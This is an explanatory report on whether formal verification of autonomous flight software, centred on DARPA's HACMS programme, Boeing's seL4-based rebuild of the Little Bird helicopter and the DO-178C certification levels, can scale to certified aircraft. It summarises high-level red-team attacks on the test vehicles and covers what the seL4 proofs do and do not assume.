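# Formal verification of autonomous flight software: whether it can scale to certified aircraft

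## Formal verification, aircraft certification and the claim about Boeing

Formal verification uses computer-checked mathematical proof to show that software satisfies its specification, a precise statement of what it must do. Such proofs would be valuable for flight software because it reads an aircraft's sensors and moves its controls, a fault in it can kill everyone on board, and testing covers only a small part of what it will meet in service.

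The best-known demonstration on an aircraft came from High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS), a programme that DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, ran from 2012 to 2017. Boeing engineers rebuilt part of the software of the Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly itself, on top of seL4, a small operating-system kernel with a machine-checked proof. A kernel is the core program that controls what every other program can access. In February 2017, the helicopter kept flying safely while attackers controlled its camera software.

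*Formally Verified Software in the Real World* (Klein et al., 2018), an article by members of the seL4 team, says that "most of the re-engineering was done by Boeing engineers" and describes those engineers as people "who are not formal-method experts". The need for specialists has always been the bottleneck in formal verification. DARPA's *Formal Methods Examples* lists two related drawbacks: some techniques demand expertise, and ordinary developers face a steep learning curve. Readers have therefore inferred from Boeing's experience that any competent aerospace company may be able to build verified software.

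The wording supports a narrower claim, because re-engineering a system is a different job from proving it correct. Klein and colleagues add that Boeing's team used methods, tools and components from the research partners, and the central proof about seL4 dates from 2009, three years before HACMS began. DARPA's own case study, *HACMS*, instead credits a "Blue Team" of formal methods researchers with securing first a small quadcopter and then the helicopter. Both accounts can be true, and together they suggest that aerospace engineers can build a system around parts that specialists have proved correct. They don't suggest that the same engineers could have produced the proofs, and neither deals with what a civil regulator would want to see.

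### What a proof shows, and three ways to get one

Suppose a function averages the readings of two altimeters, in feet, on a processor that stores whole numbers in 16 bits. The largest number it can hold is 32,767. The obvious code adds the readings and halves the sum. This works at 10,000 feet, but at 20,000 feet the sum is 40,000, which doesn't fit. On a typical processor it wraps round to −25,536, and the function returns an altitude of −12,768 feet. Testing only up to 16,000 feet will not reveal the fault.

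A better version adds half the gap between the two readings to the lower one. Its specification might require that, for any two readings from 0 to 30,000, the function returns their midpoint, rounded down, and no intermediate result exceeds 32,767. Call the lower reading L, the higher one H and the gap d = H − L. The gap is between 0 and 30,000, so it is within the limit. Half the gap, rounded down, is never more than the gap, so the result is between L and H and is also within the limit. Doubling the rounded half gives d or d − 1, so doubling the result gives L + H or L + H − 1. The result is therefore the midpoint, rounded down.

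Those few lines cover all of the about 900 million pairs of readings. A computer could try every pair in this case. With two 32-bit inputs, there would be about 18 billion billion pairs, and the proof would be the same length.

Now suppose one altimeter fails and reads zero. The function returns half the true altitude, exactly as specified. *Explicate '78* (Holloway and Graydon, 2018), a NASA study of the reasoning behind civil software guidance, makes the general point that software can satisfy its requirements perfectly "yet fail to perform its intended function" if the requirements poorly describe what the aircraft needs.

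Engineers have three main ways to get such guarantees, which differ a lot in what they can show and how much human work they take.

Abstract interpretation takes the least preparation, and engineers can run it on very large programs. An analyser goes through the code tracking ranges of values instead of individual values. For the faulty version, it computes that each reading lies between 0 and 30,000 and the sum between 0 and 60,000, so it raises an alarm. It can also raise false alarms. On the corrected version, an analyser that tracks only ranges doesn't retain the fact that H is at least L. It therefore computes that the gap lies between −30,000 and 30,000 and that the result could be as high as 45,000, and it flags correct code. An analyser that also tracks relations between variables can clear the alarm; otherwise a person has to. If the analyser raises no alarms, that establishes that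 certain errors cannot happen, such as overflow, division by zero or reading outside an array, but not normally that the answer is a midpoint.

Model checking suits logic that switches between modes. Suppose an aircraft has two altimeters. The software can drop one that looks faulty and readmit it later, and engineers want to verify that it never drops both. Each altimeter is healthy or faulty, and in use or dropped, so a model of the pair has 16 states. The checker follows every possible step from the starting state until it has covered all reachable states or found a violation. If it finds one, it outputs the exact sequence of steps that led to it, which engineers can replay. Engineers write the model and the property, and the checker searches automatically. The number of states grows quickly, and adding thirty on/off flags turns 16 states into about 17 billion. The result also applies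 only to the model, which the code may not match. Some checkers work directly on source code, usually by limiting how many steps they follow.

Theorem proving is the most general method and takes the most labour. It can establish anything that people can state in the logic, including the midpoint property, and nothing in principle limits the size of the program. A person, or now possibly an AI system, has to supply the intermediate results of the argument and, for each loop, a statement that stays true on every pass. A proof checker then examines every step.

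seL4 is the standard example. Its 10,000 lines of C carry a proof of functional correctness, meaning that the specification predicts every behaviour of the code. They also carry a proof of integrity, meaning that no program running on the kernel can alter data that the access policy does not let it alter. Projects can mix the methods, too. Klein and colleagues used theorem proving for the kernel and thought model checking could automate much of the analysis of the architecture above it.

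### How regulators approve aircraft software

Civil regulators certify software only as part of a larger product. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issues a type certificate for the design of a product, which its *Original Design Approval Process* defines as an aircraft, an aircraft engine or a propeller. The federal rule reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Issue of type certificate* requires the applicant to submit the design with the test reports and computations that show it meets the airworthiness requirements. Each aircraft built to that design then needs its own standard airworthiness certificate. Under the federal rules in the eCFR's *Airworthiness Certificates*, the FAA may inspect the aircraft to determine that it conforms to the approved design and is in condition for safe operation.

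An experimental certificate lets a particular aircraft fly for a stated purpose. The eCFR's *Issue of experimental airworthiness certificates* lists research and development first among those purposes, and a certificate for research lasts up to three years before renewal. Lancair Owners' *Blazing a New Trail in a "Special" Place*, written for private builders, explains that the category is for aircraft that have no type certificate or do not conform to the one they have. Many designs fly under an experimental certificate before getting a type certificate, because manufacturers need to fly an aircraft to gather the evidence for approving it. But an experimental flight doesn't mean that the FAA has approved the design for general use, let alone accepted a proof about the software. Klein and colleagues report that the FAA required a safety pilot aboard the Little Bird, and they claim no civil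 approval for its rebuilt software.

Software enters the process as part of either an aircraft under type certification or a piece of equipment that the FAA authorises against a technical standard order, a minimum performance standard for that kind of equipment. For both routes, the FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) recognises DO-178C, a guidance document that the standards body RTCA issued in December 2011. EASA's *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178* does the same for Europe. Applicants can use other acceptable means of showing compliance, but those who choose DO-178C must satisfy every objective that applies. The FAA also recognises DO-333, a supplement on formal methods.

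The number of objectives that apply depends on the design assurance level, which the people assessing the whole system's safety set according to how bad the consequences would be if the software misbehaved. *A Practical Implementation of Customized Scrum-Based Agile Framework in Aerospace Software Development* (Umer, 2025) gives the figures below. Structural coverage measures how thoroughly the tests exercise the code.

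| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | Structural coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic: deaths and loss of the aircraft | 71 | Each condition shown to affect its decision independently |
| B | Hazardous: serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 69 | Every decision goes both ways |
| C | Major: crew much less able to cope, some distress or injury | 62 | Every statement runs |
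| D | Minor: slightly more work for the crew | 26 | None |
| E | No effect on safety | 0 | None |

The number of objectives at each level is a poor guide to the amount of work. *Beyond Tradition* (2023) points out that *DO-178C* warns against treating its tables as checklists. Holloway and Graydon's analysis makes it possible to see that the increase of 36 objectives from level D to level C comes partly from low-level requirements, the detailed statements from which programmers write individual functions. Level D has no objectives about these requirements, so a unit proof, which shows that one function meets its low-level requirement, starts to replace required evidence only at level C.

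Level B has seven more objectives than level C: three about compatibility with the target computer, three about whether the developers can verify their requirements and code, and decision coverage. Twelve objectives that already applied at level C also need independence at level B, which means that someone other than the author must do the checking, but this doesn't change the total. Level A adds two objectives, the stricter coverage criterion and a check on any machine code that has no counterpart in the source, and requires independence for more objectives overall.

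Holloway and Graydon also found that the guidance seldom gives a reason why a particular set of objectives is enough. Anyone who wants to replace a test with a proof therefore has to work out what the test was meant to establish.

Embedded Computing's *Testing safety-certifiable software* describes software approval as belonging to a given installation on given hardware. A kernel such as seL4 might need level A evidence in a flight control computer and much less in a camera system. Its makers can prove it once, but each aircraft or equipment project must still show that the proof addresses its own requirements, hardware and level. Some evidence does carry over, because the FAA lets software approved under earlier editions of DO-178 keep its original approval in a new installation if nobody has modified the software, its level is high enough and its service history is acceptable.

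### Three meanings of scale

Klein and colleagues use the word "scale" in two ways that seem to conflict. One of their headline findings is that formal proof, combined with a kernel that enforces the architecture, can scale to real systems at low cost. A few paragraphs later they say that formal verification is "not yet ready for such scale", meaning all the software on the HACMS vehicles. These statements can both be true, because a small proved kernel can protect a large system even if the rest is unproved. But a reader who hears only that the method "scales" can't tell which meaning is intended.

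The most familiar measure of scale is how many lines of code people can verify, but this depends on how strong a property they are trying to prove. An automatic analyser may rule out overflow in a very large program, while proving full functional correctness for 10,000 lines was a landmark. Line totals can also mislead. DARPA reports that the HACMS team rewrote about 80,000 of the quadcopter's 100,000 lines "with formal methods", which could include code written in a language that prevents certain errors but not proved to do the right thing.

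A verification method could handle any amount of code and still be used in few aircraft programmes. Each programme has its own design, suppliers, safety assessment and dealings with the regulator, and someone has to pay for the proofs and maintain them when the code changes. DARPA says it has since applied the HACMS tools to satellites and self-driving convoy trucks. This is evidence of reuse, though neither is a type-certificated aircraft.

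The difficulty of verification also depends on what the software does. The software's architecture can enforce the isolation of a camera from the flight controls, but showing that a control law keeps an aircraft stable needs mathematics about the aircraft as well as the code. Nobody has a complete specification to prove against for a function that recognises a runway in a camera image, and a learned component's behaviour comes from training data instead of from requirements that a programmer followed line by line. *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (2022) argues that such a system can meet the objectives of DO-178C despite "major incompatibilities" with traditional development. The argument is for level D, where a failure has only minor effects and 26 objectives apply. An autonomous aircraft whose learned software decides where to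 land would fall under a much stricter level.

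## What Boeing's engineers changed on the Little Bird helicopter

Kathleen Fisher, who started HACMS at DARPA, explains in *DARPA's HACMS Program* that researchers developed their tools on a small quadcopter that all of them could open up and change. Boeing's engineers then applied the tools to the Little Bird, which nobody outside Boeing could access. Fisher says the programme had three 18-month phases. A red team of professional penetration testers attacked both aircraft at the start and after each phase.

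The most detailed account of Boeing's part is Rockwell Collins' *Secure Mathematically-Assured Composition of Control Models* (2017), the final report of the team that worked on both aircraft. Rockwell Collins, an avionics company, led the team, and three Boeing engineers co-wrote the report. The other main accounts also come from participants or from DARPA, which paid for the work, so agreement among them isn't independent confirmation.

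### The helicopter before HACMS

The Little Bird is a 32-foot-long light helicopter that first flew with its autonomous system in September 2004. It generally carries a safety pilot, who can switch the system off.

That system has two computers. The mission computer receives commands from the ground, translates them into the helicopter's own messages and manages the camera. At the start of HACMS it ran about 87,000 lines of C++ on Linux. The flight control computer, which reads the sensors and moves the controls, ran about 20,000 lines of C in a single loop that repeated 50 times a second. During the programme Boeing moved this code to VxWorks, a commercial real-time operating system, and it grew to about 40,000 lines.

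Ground stations command the helicopter through a NATO protocol that assigns each station a level of control. Level 3 lets a station operate the camera, level 4 adds navigating the aircraft, and level 5 adds launching and recovering it.

The red team attacked this original version in 2013 and broke in within an hour, according to Cofer, Gacek and colleagues in *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software*. It exploited configuration and memory faults involving third-party components. Klein and colleagues write in *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* that the team could have crashed the helicopter or sent it wherever they liked. DARPA's *Revolutionizing Cyber Resiliency for Military Systems* says Boeing's engineers had been confident that the system was immune.

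The testers had the source code and the documentation, so an attacker without them would probably have needed longer than an hour. But the original software had no internal barriers, so an intruder who got into any part of the mission computer, such as the program that records flight data, could reach the rest.

### What changed in each phase

Boeing replaced the software in stages, and the strength of the evidence varies from part to part. Ivory, listed in the table, is a programming language that the software company Galois designed for HACMS to rule out memory errors.

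| Phase | Proofs | New code in Ivory | Old code still in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | seL4's existing proofs, for a different type of processor | None | Everything above the kernel on the mission computer; everything on the flight control computer |
| 2 | Some properties of a model of the mission computer's message handling | Authentication, the check on control levels and part of the flight software on the mission computer | Camera software and data recorder, on Linux; everything on the flight control computer |
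| 3 | None for the flight control software that flew | Route following and input/output on the flight control computer | Inner control loop and VxWorks; camera software and data recorder |

In phase 1, Boeing's engineers described the system in AADL, a modelling language for specifying which programs run on which computers and what passes between them. They also put seL4 underneath the existing Linux system to act as a hypervisor, a program that runs whole operating systems as guests. Klein and colleagues acknowledge that this step adds no security on its own. All the old software was still in one partition, and the step was meant to let the engineers divide it up later.

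The mission computer's old Pentium processor lacked the hardware support that seL4 needs to host a guest system, so Boeing replaced it with an Intel Core i7. The change matters to the claim that the helicopter flew on a verified kernel, because each seL4 proof covers a particular version of the kernel on a particular type of processor. The most complete proofs are for ARM chips, and according to Rockwell Collins, about half the code differs between the ARM and Intel versions.

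In September 2017, seven months after the last demonstration flight, Rockwell Collins reported that the seL4 proof for 64-bit Intel processors still rested on open assumptions about the C code. Gerwin Klein later announced on the seL4 mailing list that this proof was complete, but said that it did not yet cover VT-x, the Intel feature for hosting guest systems, and that the security proofs existed only for ARM. seL4's *Verified Configurations* still lists the Intel version as verified only without hypervisor mode, and its *Supported platforms* shows no proofs for 32-bit Intel.

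The Little Bird relied on VT-x to keep its Linux partitions apart, so no finished proof covered its kernel as flown, although the final report calls that kernel formally verified. The kernel was closely related to a proved one, which is good evidence of quality but not a proof. The quadcopter is a better example because its mission computer had an ARM chip, and during HACMS the seL4 team proved that the C code of the ARM hypervisor version meets its specification.

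In phase 2, Boeing split the mission computer's program into two parts, one that handled routes and commands to the flight control computer and one that pointed the camera. The engineers eventually rewrote the whole flight part. They kept most of the old camera code, partly because they lacked resources, and ran it in a Linux partition. They put the data recorder in a second Linux partition. Both partitions also served as starting points for the red team's attacks.

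The engineers also added three safeguards. Authentication rejects commands that do not come from a recognised ground station. A second component rejects commands that require a higher level of control than the station has. A geo-fence keeps the helicopter within a rectangle on the map by refusing routes that leave it and making the helicopter loiter when it is about to cross the edge.

Boeing wrote most of the new code in Ivory, a language that compiles to C but can't express certain mistakes, such as following a pointer that points to nothing or writing past the end of an array. Suppose an array has ten entries, numbered 0 to 9, and a faulty calculation produces the index 12. A C program would read or overwrite whatever is stored after the array. Ivory divides 12 by ten and takes the remainder, so the program uses entry 2. The faulty index can't damage other data or give an attacker a way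 in, but the program silently uses the wrong entry. Boeing's engineers warned that this can cause subtle logic errors that are hard to find.

Ivory's guarantee is therefore much weaker than a proof that code meets its specification. Even this guarantee was unproved, since Rockwell Collins describes a formal proof that Ivory always produces memory-safe C as work in progress. The compiler handles overflow and division by zero by inserting checks that run during flight. The quadcopter's autopilot had about 2,500 of them, and its developers hoped to prove later that none could fail. They had tried model checking early on, but it could not handle the whole program as it grew, and many of the checks depended on what the hardware might send.

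Boeing's engineers translated their 87,000 lines of C++ into Ivory instead of trying to prove the C++ correct. They first simplified the code until it resembled Ivory, for instance by giving every data structure a fixed size, and then translated it piece by piece. Their approach fell between verifying existing software and developing code and proof together. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) lists the decision to do the latter among the reasons why formal methods had become practical.

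The researchers proved properties of a model of the design of Boeing's new mission software. They described five components and wrote contracts for the main ones, stating what each component guarantees if its inputs are as expected. A model checker then searched for a case in which every component met its contract but the whole system broke a rule. With this method, they proved that a navigation command reaches the flight software only if the station in control holds at least level 4. They also proved that a request for control arriving at level 3 takes effect within 200 milliseconds, along with two simple facts about flight modes. They could not prove two other rules about modes because they had no complete description of how the software switches modes.

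Under another rule, the helicopter could enter its manual waypoint mode only while a station held level 4 or 5. The checker found a counterexample in which a station at level 4 sends the command and gives up control while the software is still processing it, so the mode changes after the level has dropped to 0. The researchers thought they had probably misstated the rule, because it should depend on the level when the command arrived.

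The model also assumed that programs never interrupt each other and that a new message overwrites the previous one, neither of which was true on the helicopter. The researchers argued that interruptions could not affect the properties they had proved, because each program needs only a tiny fraction of the time available to it. They had no good way to model the message queues, and said only that the results still gave "some assurance of correctness". The proof also assumes that each component's code satisfies its contract. Someone still has to show this by testing or further proof, even if the code is written in Ivory.

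In phase 3, Boeing worked on the flight control computer. Its main task has three parts: code that exchanges data with the sensors and other devices, an outer loop that steers the helicopter along its route, and an inner loop that does the fast, low-level control. Boeing rewrote the device code and the outer loop in Ivory and left the inner loop in C. An attacker can reach the inner loop only through the other two parts, so those were the right ones to rewrite for security. This reasoning is not evidence that the inner loop controls the helicopter correctly.

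seL4 did not support the flight control computer's PowerPC processor, so the engineers kept VxWorks on that computer. Cofer and colleagues considered this acceptable because the mission computer sits between the flight control computer and the outside world. Keeping VxWorks made some of the programming awkward, because many VxWorks functions expect a null pointer where an argument has no value, and Ivory forbids null pointers. The engineers declared those arguments as ordinary numbers and passed zero. At such boundaries with older code, safety again depended on the programmer avoiding mistakes.

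The last new component detects whether the helicopter is on the ground, and an error can destroy the aircraft. If it classifies a flying helicopter as landed, the software applies gentler control settings that are too weak to keep the helicopter stable in the air. If it classifies a helicopter on the ground as flying, the helicopter can roll over. Boeing produced this component with Spiral, a tool from Carnegie Mellon University and the company SpiralGen. Spiral turns a mathematical description of an algorithm into code through formally verified steps.

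Boeing never flew this function, although it came closer to being proved correct than any of the other new flight control code. A flight demonstration would have meant compromising the function near the ground, and Boeing judged the risk unnecessary even with a safety pilot aboard. In a simulator, the new version correctly handled an attack that caused a floating-point error. However, the algorithm was so simple that it used few of the tool's more advanced features.

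### The flights and the attacks

The helicopter flew with the new software in July 2015, at the end of phase 2, from Boeing's site in Mesa, Arizona. After a check flight on 21 July, the demonstration on 24 July showed that the helicopter still flew as expected, but it did not include an attack on the helicopter.

The final demonstration, on 9 February 2017, included two staged attacks. The plan was to fly a first sortie with the original software, to show that an attack would work, and a second with the new software.

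For the first attack, the red team built a malicious maintenance device from a Raspberry Pi Zero, a computer smaller than a credit card. When plugged into the data recorder's usual USB socket, it acted as a keyboard and typed commands that installed a virus. The virus repeatedly commanded the camera to fold away, which would have ended the mission. The attack worked on the original software, but on the new software the virus stayed in the data recorder's partition and could not reach the camera or the flight functions.

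Boeing itself prepared the second attack, which simulated an enemy tampering with a camera supplier's software. In one mode, the helicopter circles whatever point its camera is aimed at. Boeing changed the camera software to report a false point, on a mountain just outside the geo-fence. The helicopter headed towards it, but the geo-fence made it loiter before it could cross the boundary.

Isolation explains only the first of these results. The camera software was allowed to send the flight software the direction the camera was pointing, and it did so in the correct format, so no kernel would have stopped it. The helicopter was protected by a new check on its position, which Boeing's engineers had thought to add. That check is not among the properties the researchers proved.

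*Formally Verified Software in the Real World* treats the willingness to stage an attack with a human on board as a sign that something had changed dramatically. DARPA even writes that its team was prepared to risk the lives of two test pilots. The flight looks less risky in the final report, which mentions one safety pilot. The pilot could override the autonomous system, and Rockwell Collins says this kept the flight safe no matter what anyone changed on the mission computer. The attacks were also scripted, one of them by Boeing. The flight is good evidence that the new software did not harm the helicopter's real-time performance, but the red team's assessments are more informative about security.

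After phase 1, the red team concentrated on remote attacks. In later phases it also attacked from inside the aircraft, and Fisher reports that it could run its own code, with full administrator rights, in a partition that held old software. It could not disrupt the rebuilt parts of either vehicle. DARPA says the red team had six weeks with the Little Bird. Cofer and colleagues quote the red team's final report, which called the vehicles "resilient against most forms of attack" and identified no memory corruption, arithmetic faults or breaches of isolation in the formally verified components it assessed.

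This is a large change from a break-in within an hour, but it shows only that skilled people with full information failed in a limited time, and it applies only to the rebuilt parts. DARPA says nobody has hacked the system to this day. That is stronger evidence for the quadcopter, which also survived a public challenge at the DEF CON hacking conference, than for the helicopter, which few outsiders can get near.

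The quadcopter also provided a clearer comparison of software with and without the protection. In April 2017, the team flew it with two versions, both running the camera program in a Linux partition. The unverified version had a flaw in the barrier around the partition. Attackers entered through the camera's Wi-Fi link, found the encryption keys in memory, replaced them with their own and landed the quadcopter in "hostile territory". With the secure version, the attackers saw only blank memory. They then ran a program that copied itself until Linux crashed. The camera stopped working, but the operator kept control of the quadcopter and restarted the partition within seconds.

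### Who did the work

Accounts differ on how much of the work Boeing's engineers did. Klein and colleagues credit them with "most of the re-engineering". According to the final report, the engineers applied the technologies "with the unstinting support of the technology researchers". Cofer and colleagues, several of whom also wrote the final report, repeat that sentence almost word for word but change "unstinting support" to "some support". Their conclusion credits Boeing's engineers with all of the modification and re-engineering.

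According to the final report, Boeing's engineers wrote most of the new Ivory code, including all of it on the flight control computer. Galois helped with authentication and the check on control levels, the two components that determine whether the helicopter follows a command from the ground. Carnegie Mellon and SpiralGen helped with the component that detects landing. The researchers did the model checking, using requirements from Boeing.

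Boeing's engineers therefore seem to have done most of the rewriting and integration. The restriction on access also supports this, since outside researchers could not simply take over the helicopter's code. Some of the engineers came from Boeing's defence business rather than its research division, which makes the result more relevant to ordinary projects. But they could call on the tools' inventors, and a company using the same tools today without that help would have a harder task.

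### What Boeing's engineers found difficult

The most instructive fault was a buffer overflow, a kind of error that Ivory is meant to prevent. Two tools had each generated a description of the same data structure. Code from the Ivory compiler treated one field as 300 bytes long, but the tool that generated the connecting code from the AADL model had made it 67. When the Ivory code cleared the field, it wrote more than 200 bytes past the end, overwrote the function's return address, and crashed the program. Ivory's guarantee assumes that all the code comes from Ivory, and nothing checked that the two tools' descriptions matched.

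The tools were also slow. Ivory's compile time seemed to grow exponentially with the size of the code. Nobody noticed this in phase 2, when the components were small. In phase 3, changing one file on the flight control computer could mean waiting ten minutes, and rebuilding the whole system could take more than 20.

Debugging was harder than usual because so much of the running code came from generators. An engineer who saw a symptom in the generated C had to trace it back through several layers to something a person had written. The security features also hindered debugging, since authentication could make it difficult to restart one part of the system.

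Ivory had few libraries. In Ivory, an array's length is part of its type, so engineers needed a separate text-handling function for every length of text. They also had to copy the definitions of existing C functions into Ivory by hand and keep them up to date. Some familiar C features were missing for no clear reason, which made translating old code more cumbersome and error-prone.

The AADL model showed the network link between the two computers, but the tools did not generate the code for that link, so its correctness depended entirely on the engineers.

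The quadcopter team had different problems, mostly with device drivers, the programs that operate particular pieces of hardware. Drivers caused that team more debugging and delay than anything else. One driver failed to clear the signal that had called it, so the signal kept coming back and the quadcopter eventually failed. This happened only under heavy load. The team found the cause two weeks before its phase 2 demonstration, after at least a month of one person's work. Another driver's clock ran 33% slow.

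The seL4 proof could not have revealed these faults, because the drivers run outside the kernel. Proving a driver correct requires an accurate formal model of the device, which manufacturers rarely provide. Even the data sheets for the quadcopter's hobbyist hardware often contained errors.

### What HACMS did not attempt

HACMS gives good evidence that strong isolation can stop an intruder in one part of an aircraft's software from taking over the rest, and that aerospace engineers can build such a system with expert help. Its security goals were narrower than "verified software" suggests. Cofer and colleagues assumed that an authorised user may send any command, including one that destroys the aircraft. This makes sense for a military vehicle, whose commander may want to sacrifice it, but it gives the same power to an attacker who steals an authorised user's identity. *UAV Resilience Against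 Stealthy Attacks* (2025) makes a similar criticism of the quadcopter's autopilot, which rejects malformed messages but obeys harmful ones that are well formed. It also reports that few people have adopted that autopilot, despite its formal guarantees.

Nobody sought approval of the software for general use. The helicopter flew under an existing experimental certificate, and the US Air Force's research laboratory reviewed each demonstration. Boeing started preparing the approval for the 2015 flight eight months ahead, in November 2014. The usual package for such a flight consists of test plans, a safety plan, a hazard analysis and a flight safety review. The safety case relied on the pilot, so the reviewers did not have to decide how far to rely on a proof. Rockwell Collins lists certification, training, documentation and links to quality management systems among the issues the tools would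 still have to address before companies could use them in production.

The biggest omission for a certified aircraft is flight control. The inner control loop and the component that detects landing are the parts of the Little Bird's software that would most clearly need level A evidence, but the control loop stayed in its original C and the landing component ran only in the simulator.

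## Deciding which software to prove

Boeing's team left most of the Little Bird's software unproved, and almost any aircraft project would have to do the same. In *seL4*, Gernot Heiser (2026), whose group at UNSW Sydney created the kernel, puts its first proof at 11 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof script for 8,500 lines of C. He adds that effort grows with the square of the specification's size. By that rule, a system with a specification ten times as large would take about 1,100 person-years, while ten separate modules, each with a specification the size of seL4's, would take about 110. Heiser considers savings on that scale highly optimistic, because the modules' specifications would add up to more than the original one. Leaving most of the modules unproved saves far more effort.

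Engineers first choose the property they need to prove. They then look for the smallest set of code that must work for the property to hold, known as the trusted computing base, and isolate that code from everything else.

In *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*, Klein and colleagues apply this to the mission computer of the HACMS quadcopter. One requirement was that only authenticated commands reach the flight control computer. The designers put a small component between the radio and the flight control computer to decrypt and check every message. An attacker who takes over the radio software can then garble or drop messages but can't forge one, as long as the encryption is strong and the keys stay secret. Klein and colleagues therefore trust only this component and the isolation around it, although the driver that forwards its messages must not invent any either.

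Which software must be trusted depends on the property being proved. If the quadcopter also had to obey a command to return home within one second, the trusted set would have to include the radio software, because an attacker could violate that requirement just by dropping the message.

### What seL4's proofs establish

A program running on seL4 can use a piece of memory, a communication channel or another program only if it holds a capability for it. A capability is an unforgeable token that identifies the object and lists what the holder may do with it.

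The central proof, of functional correctness, rules out whole classes of error in the seL4 kernel, such as buffer overflows and null pointer dereferences. It doesn't show that the specification is a good one, so the seL4 team also proved properties of it, and these carry over to the C code.

One of these properties is integrity. If program A's only right is to send messages to program B, A can alter only itself, B's message buffer and whether B is waiting or ready to run. A companion theorem shows that A can never gain more rights than the policy gives it.

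Confidentiality means that a program can't obtain another program's information without permission. According to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs*, this holds only between scheduling domains, which are groups of programs that take fixed turns on the processor. Availability means that one program can't use up another's resources. For example, a program that requests a new kernel object has to supply the memory for it, so it can't exhaust other programs' memory.

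To establish binary correctness, an automatic tool checks that the compiled kernel behaves as the proof assumes the C code does, so nobody has to trust the compiler.

The security results all depend on how engineers configure the system. If they mistakenly give the camera program write access to the flight software's memory, the kernel will allow the writes even though it is working correctly. A system like the quadcopter's contains tens of thousands of kernel objects and capabilities, so the seL4 team built CAmkES, a tool that generates the configuration from a description of components and connections, along with a proof that the two match. June Andronick, one of the leaders of the verification work, warns in *What's verified, what's not, and what does it mean?* that downloading seL4 doesn't give anyone a verified kernel, and that building on a verified kernel doesn't make the whole system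 verified.

### What the proofs assume

The seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume* lists what people must still assume is correct. On Arm processors, this includes about 340 lines of assembly code, some of which manages the processor's caches, and about 1,200 lines that start the kernel. People must also assume that the hardware works as documented.

The proofs assume that no device overwrites the kernel. Many devices, such as network cards, write to memory directly without going through the processor. Some computers have a unit that restricts where each device can write, but seL4's *Verified Configurations* excludes that unit from every verified version. A faulty driver for a device that writes directly to memory could therefore break the isolation, so engineers have to verify the driver too.

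Some of these assumptions have turned out to be false. The seL4 Foundation reports no functional correctness defects in the proved code since 2009, but it has found small defects in every class of code that the proofs leave out. Its *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (2026) describes a critical defect in this unproved code that affected every earlier version on 32-bit Arm, including verified configurations. A program could keep an outdated capability for a page of memory and ask the kernel to perform a cache operation on it, which crashed the whole system. Components in systems built with CAmkES lack the rights to do this. The proofs were still valid because they assumed that cache operations were safe. Later in 2026 the developers audited more of the unproved code, and the Foundation's *seL4 News* credits the AI company Anthropic with reporting a number of the faults they fixed.

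The confidentiality proof also doesn't rule out timing leaks, in which one program infers another's secrets from how long operations take. Sison (2026) describes work to extend the proofs to these leaks, but some of the Intel and Arm processors that researchers examined lack the instructions needed to prevent all of them.

For flight control, meeting deadlines matters more than preventing leaks, so engineers need an upper limit on how long the kernel can take to respond. Researchers calculated one for an old Arm processor, but it went out of date after Arm stopped publishing how long instructions take. Heiser wrote in March 2026 that the group had re-established the analysis for open-source RISC-V processors. In July, Sillitoe, Basit and colleagues were still setting out the next steps in *Resurrecting seL4's WCET Analysis* (2026).

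A newer version of the kernel can also limit each program's processor time. It might allow a network driver 2 microseconds in every 10, so the driver can't starve a control loop. Proofcraft, a company founded by the leaders of the seL4 verification, completed the functional correctness proof for this version on RISC-V in 2026. The proof for 64-bit Arm is still in progress.

### Which processors the proofs cover

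The table combines seL4's list of verified configurations with three later or separate announcements. One is the new RISC-V proof. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 security proofs now complete on AArch64* adds confidentiality on 64-bit Arm, and Heiser's *seL4 on RISC-V Verified to Binary Code* (2021) adds binary correctness on RISC-V. Hypervisor mode lets the kernel host a whole system such as Linux.

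| Version of the kernel | Hypervisor mode | Functional correctness | Integrity and confidentiality | Binary correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit Arm | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 32-bit Arm, as hypervisor | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| 64-bit Arm | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| 64-bit RISC-V | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 64-bit RISC-V, with time limits | No | Yes | No | No |
| 64-bit Intel | No | Yes | No | No |

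A company that wants to keep its old software in a Linux partition, as Boeing did, can get security proofs only on 64-bit Arm, and it would still have to trust the compiler.

All of these proofs apply to a kernel running on a single processor core, where it can finish handling one request before it starts another. With several cores, two requests can overlap, and a proof has to cover every way their steps might interleave. Lewis (2024) calls formal verification of such a system "very hard" and proposes starting with a multikernel, which runs a separate copy of seL4 on each core. The seL4 Foundation's *Development Roadmap* schedules completion of the multikernel proof for the third quarter of 2028.

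seL4 also has an unverified multicore version in which all the cores share one kernel and take turns to enter it. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Summit 2026 Abstracts* (2026) include a finding by Guangtao Zhu of UNSW that this locking can add about 50% to the cost of critical operations. The multikernel avoids it, so the design that is easier to prove may also be faster.

### Four steps for an existing system

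Few manufacturers can start from nothing. Klein and colleagues turned the approach they used on the HACMS vehicles into a procedure for securing existing software:

1. Put the old system in a virtual machine on top of seL4. This only prepares for the later steps. Any device that the old system controls directly needs the hardware unit that limits where devices can write.
2. Split the system into several virtual machines that can exchange only the messages they need. Give shared resources, such as the network connection, their own components. Smaller partitions contain an intruder better but add communication delays and engineering work, so the team repeats this step until further splitting isn't worth it.
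3. Rewrite the critical partitions as native components that run directly on seL4 without Linux. This removes most of the code that an attacker could exploit and leaves components small enough to prove or test thoroughly. Less critical code can stay in its virtual machine.
4. Assess the whole system. For each component, ask what evidence supports it and what an attacker who controlled it could do to the others.

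On the example vehicle, the network component was ordinary C and might well have had flaws, but an attacker who controlled it could only alter encrypted packets, which the next component would reject. The camera's virtual machine was even weaker. The worst it could do was send false data, so the receiving software had to check that data.

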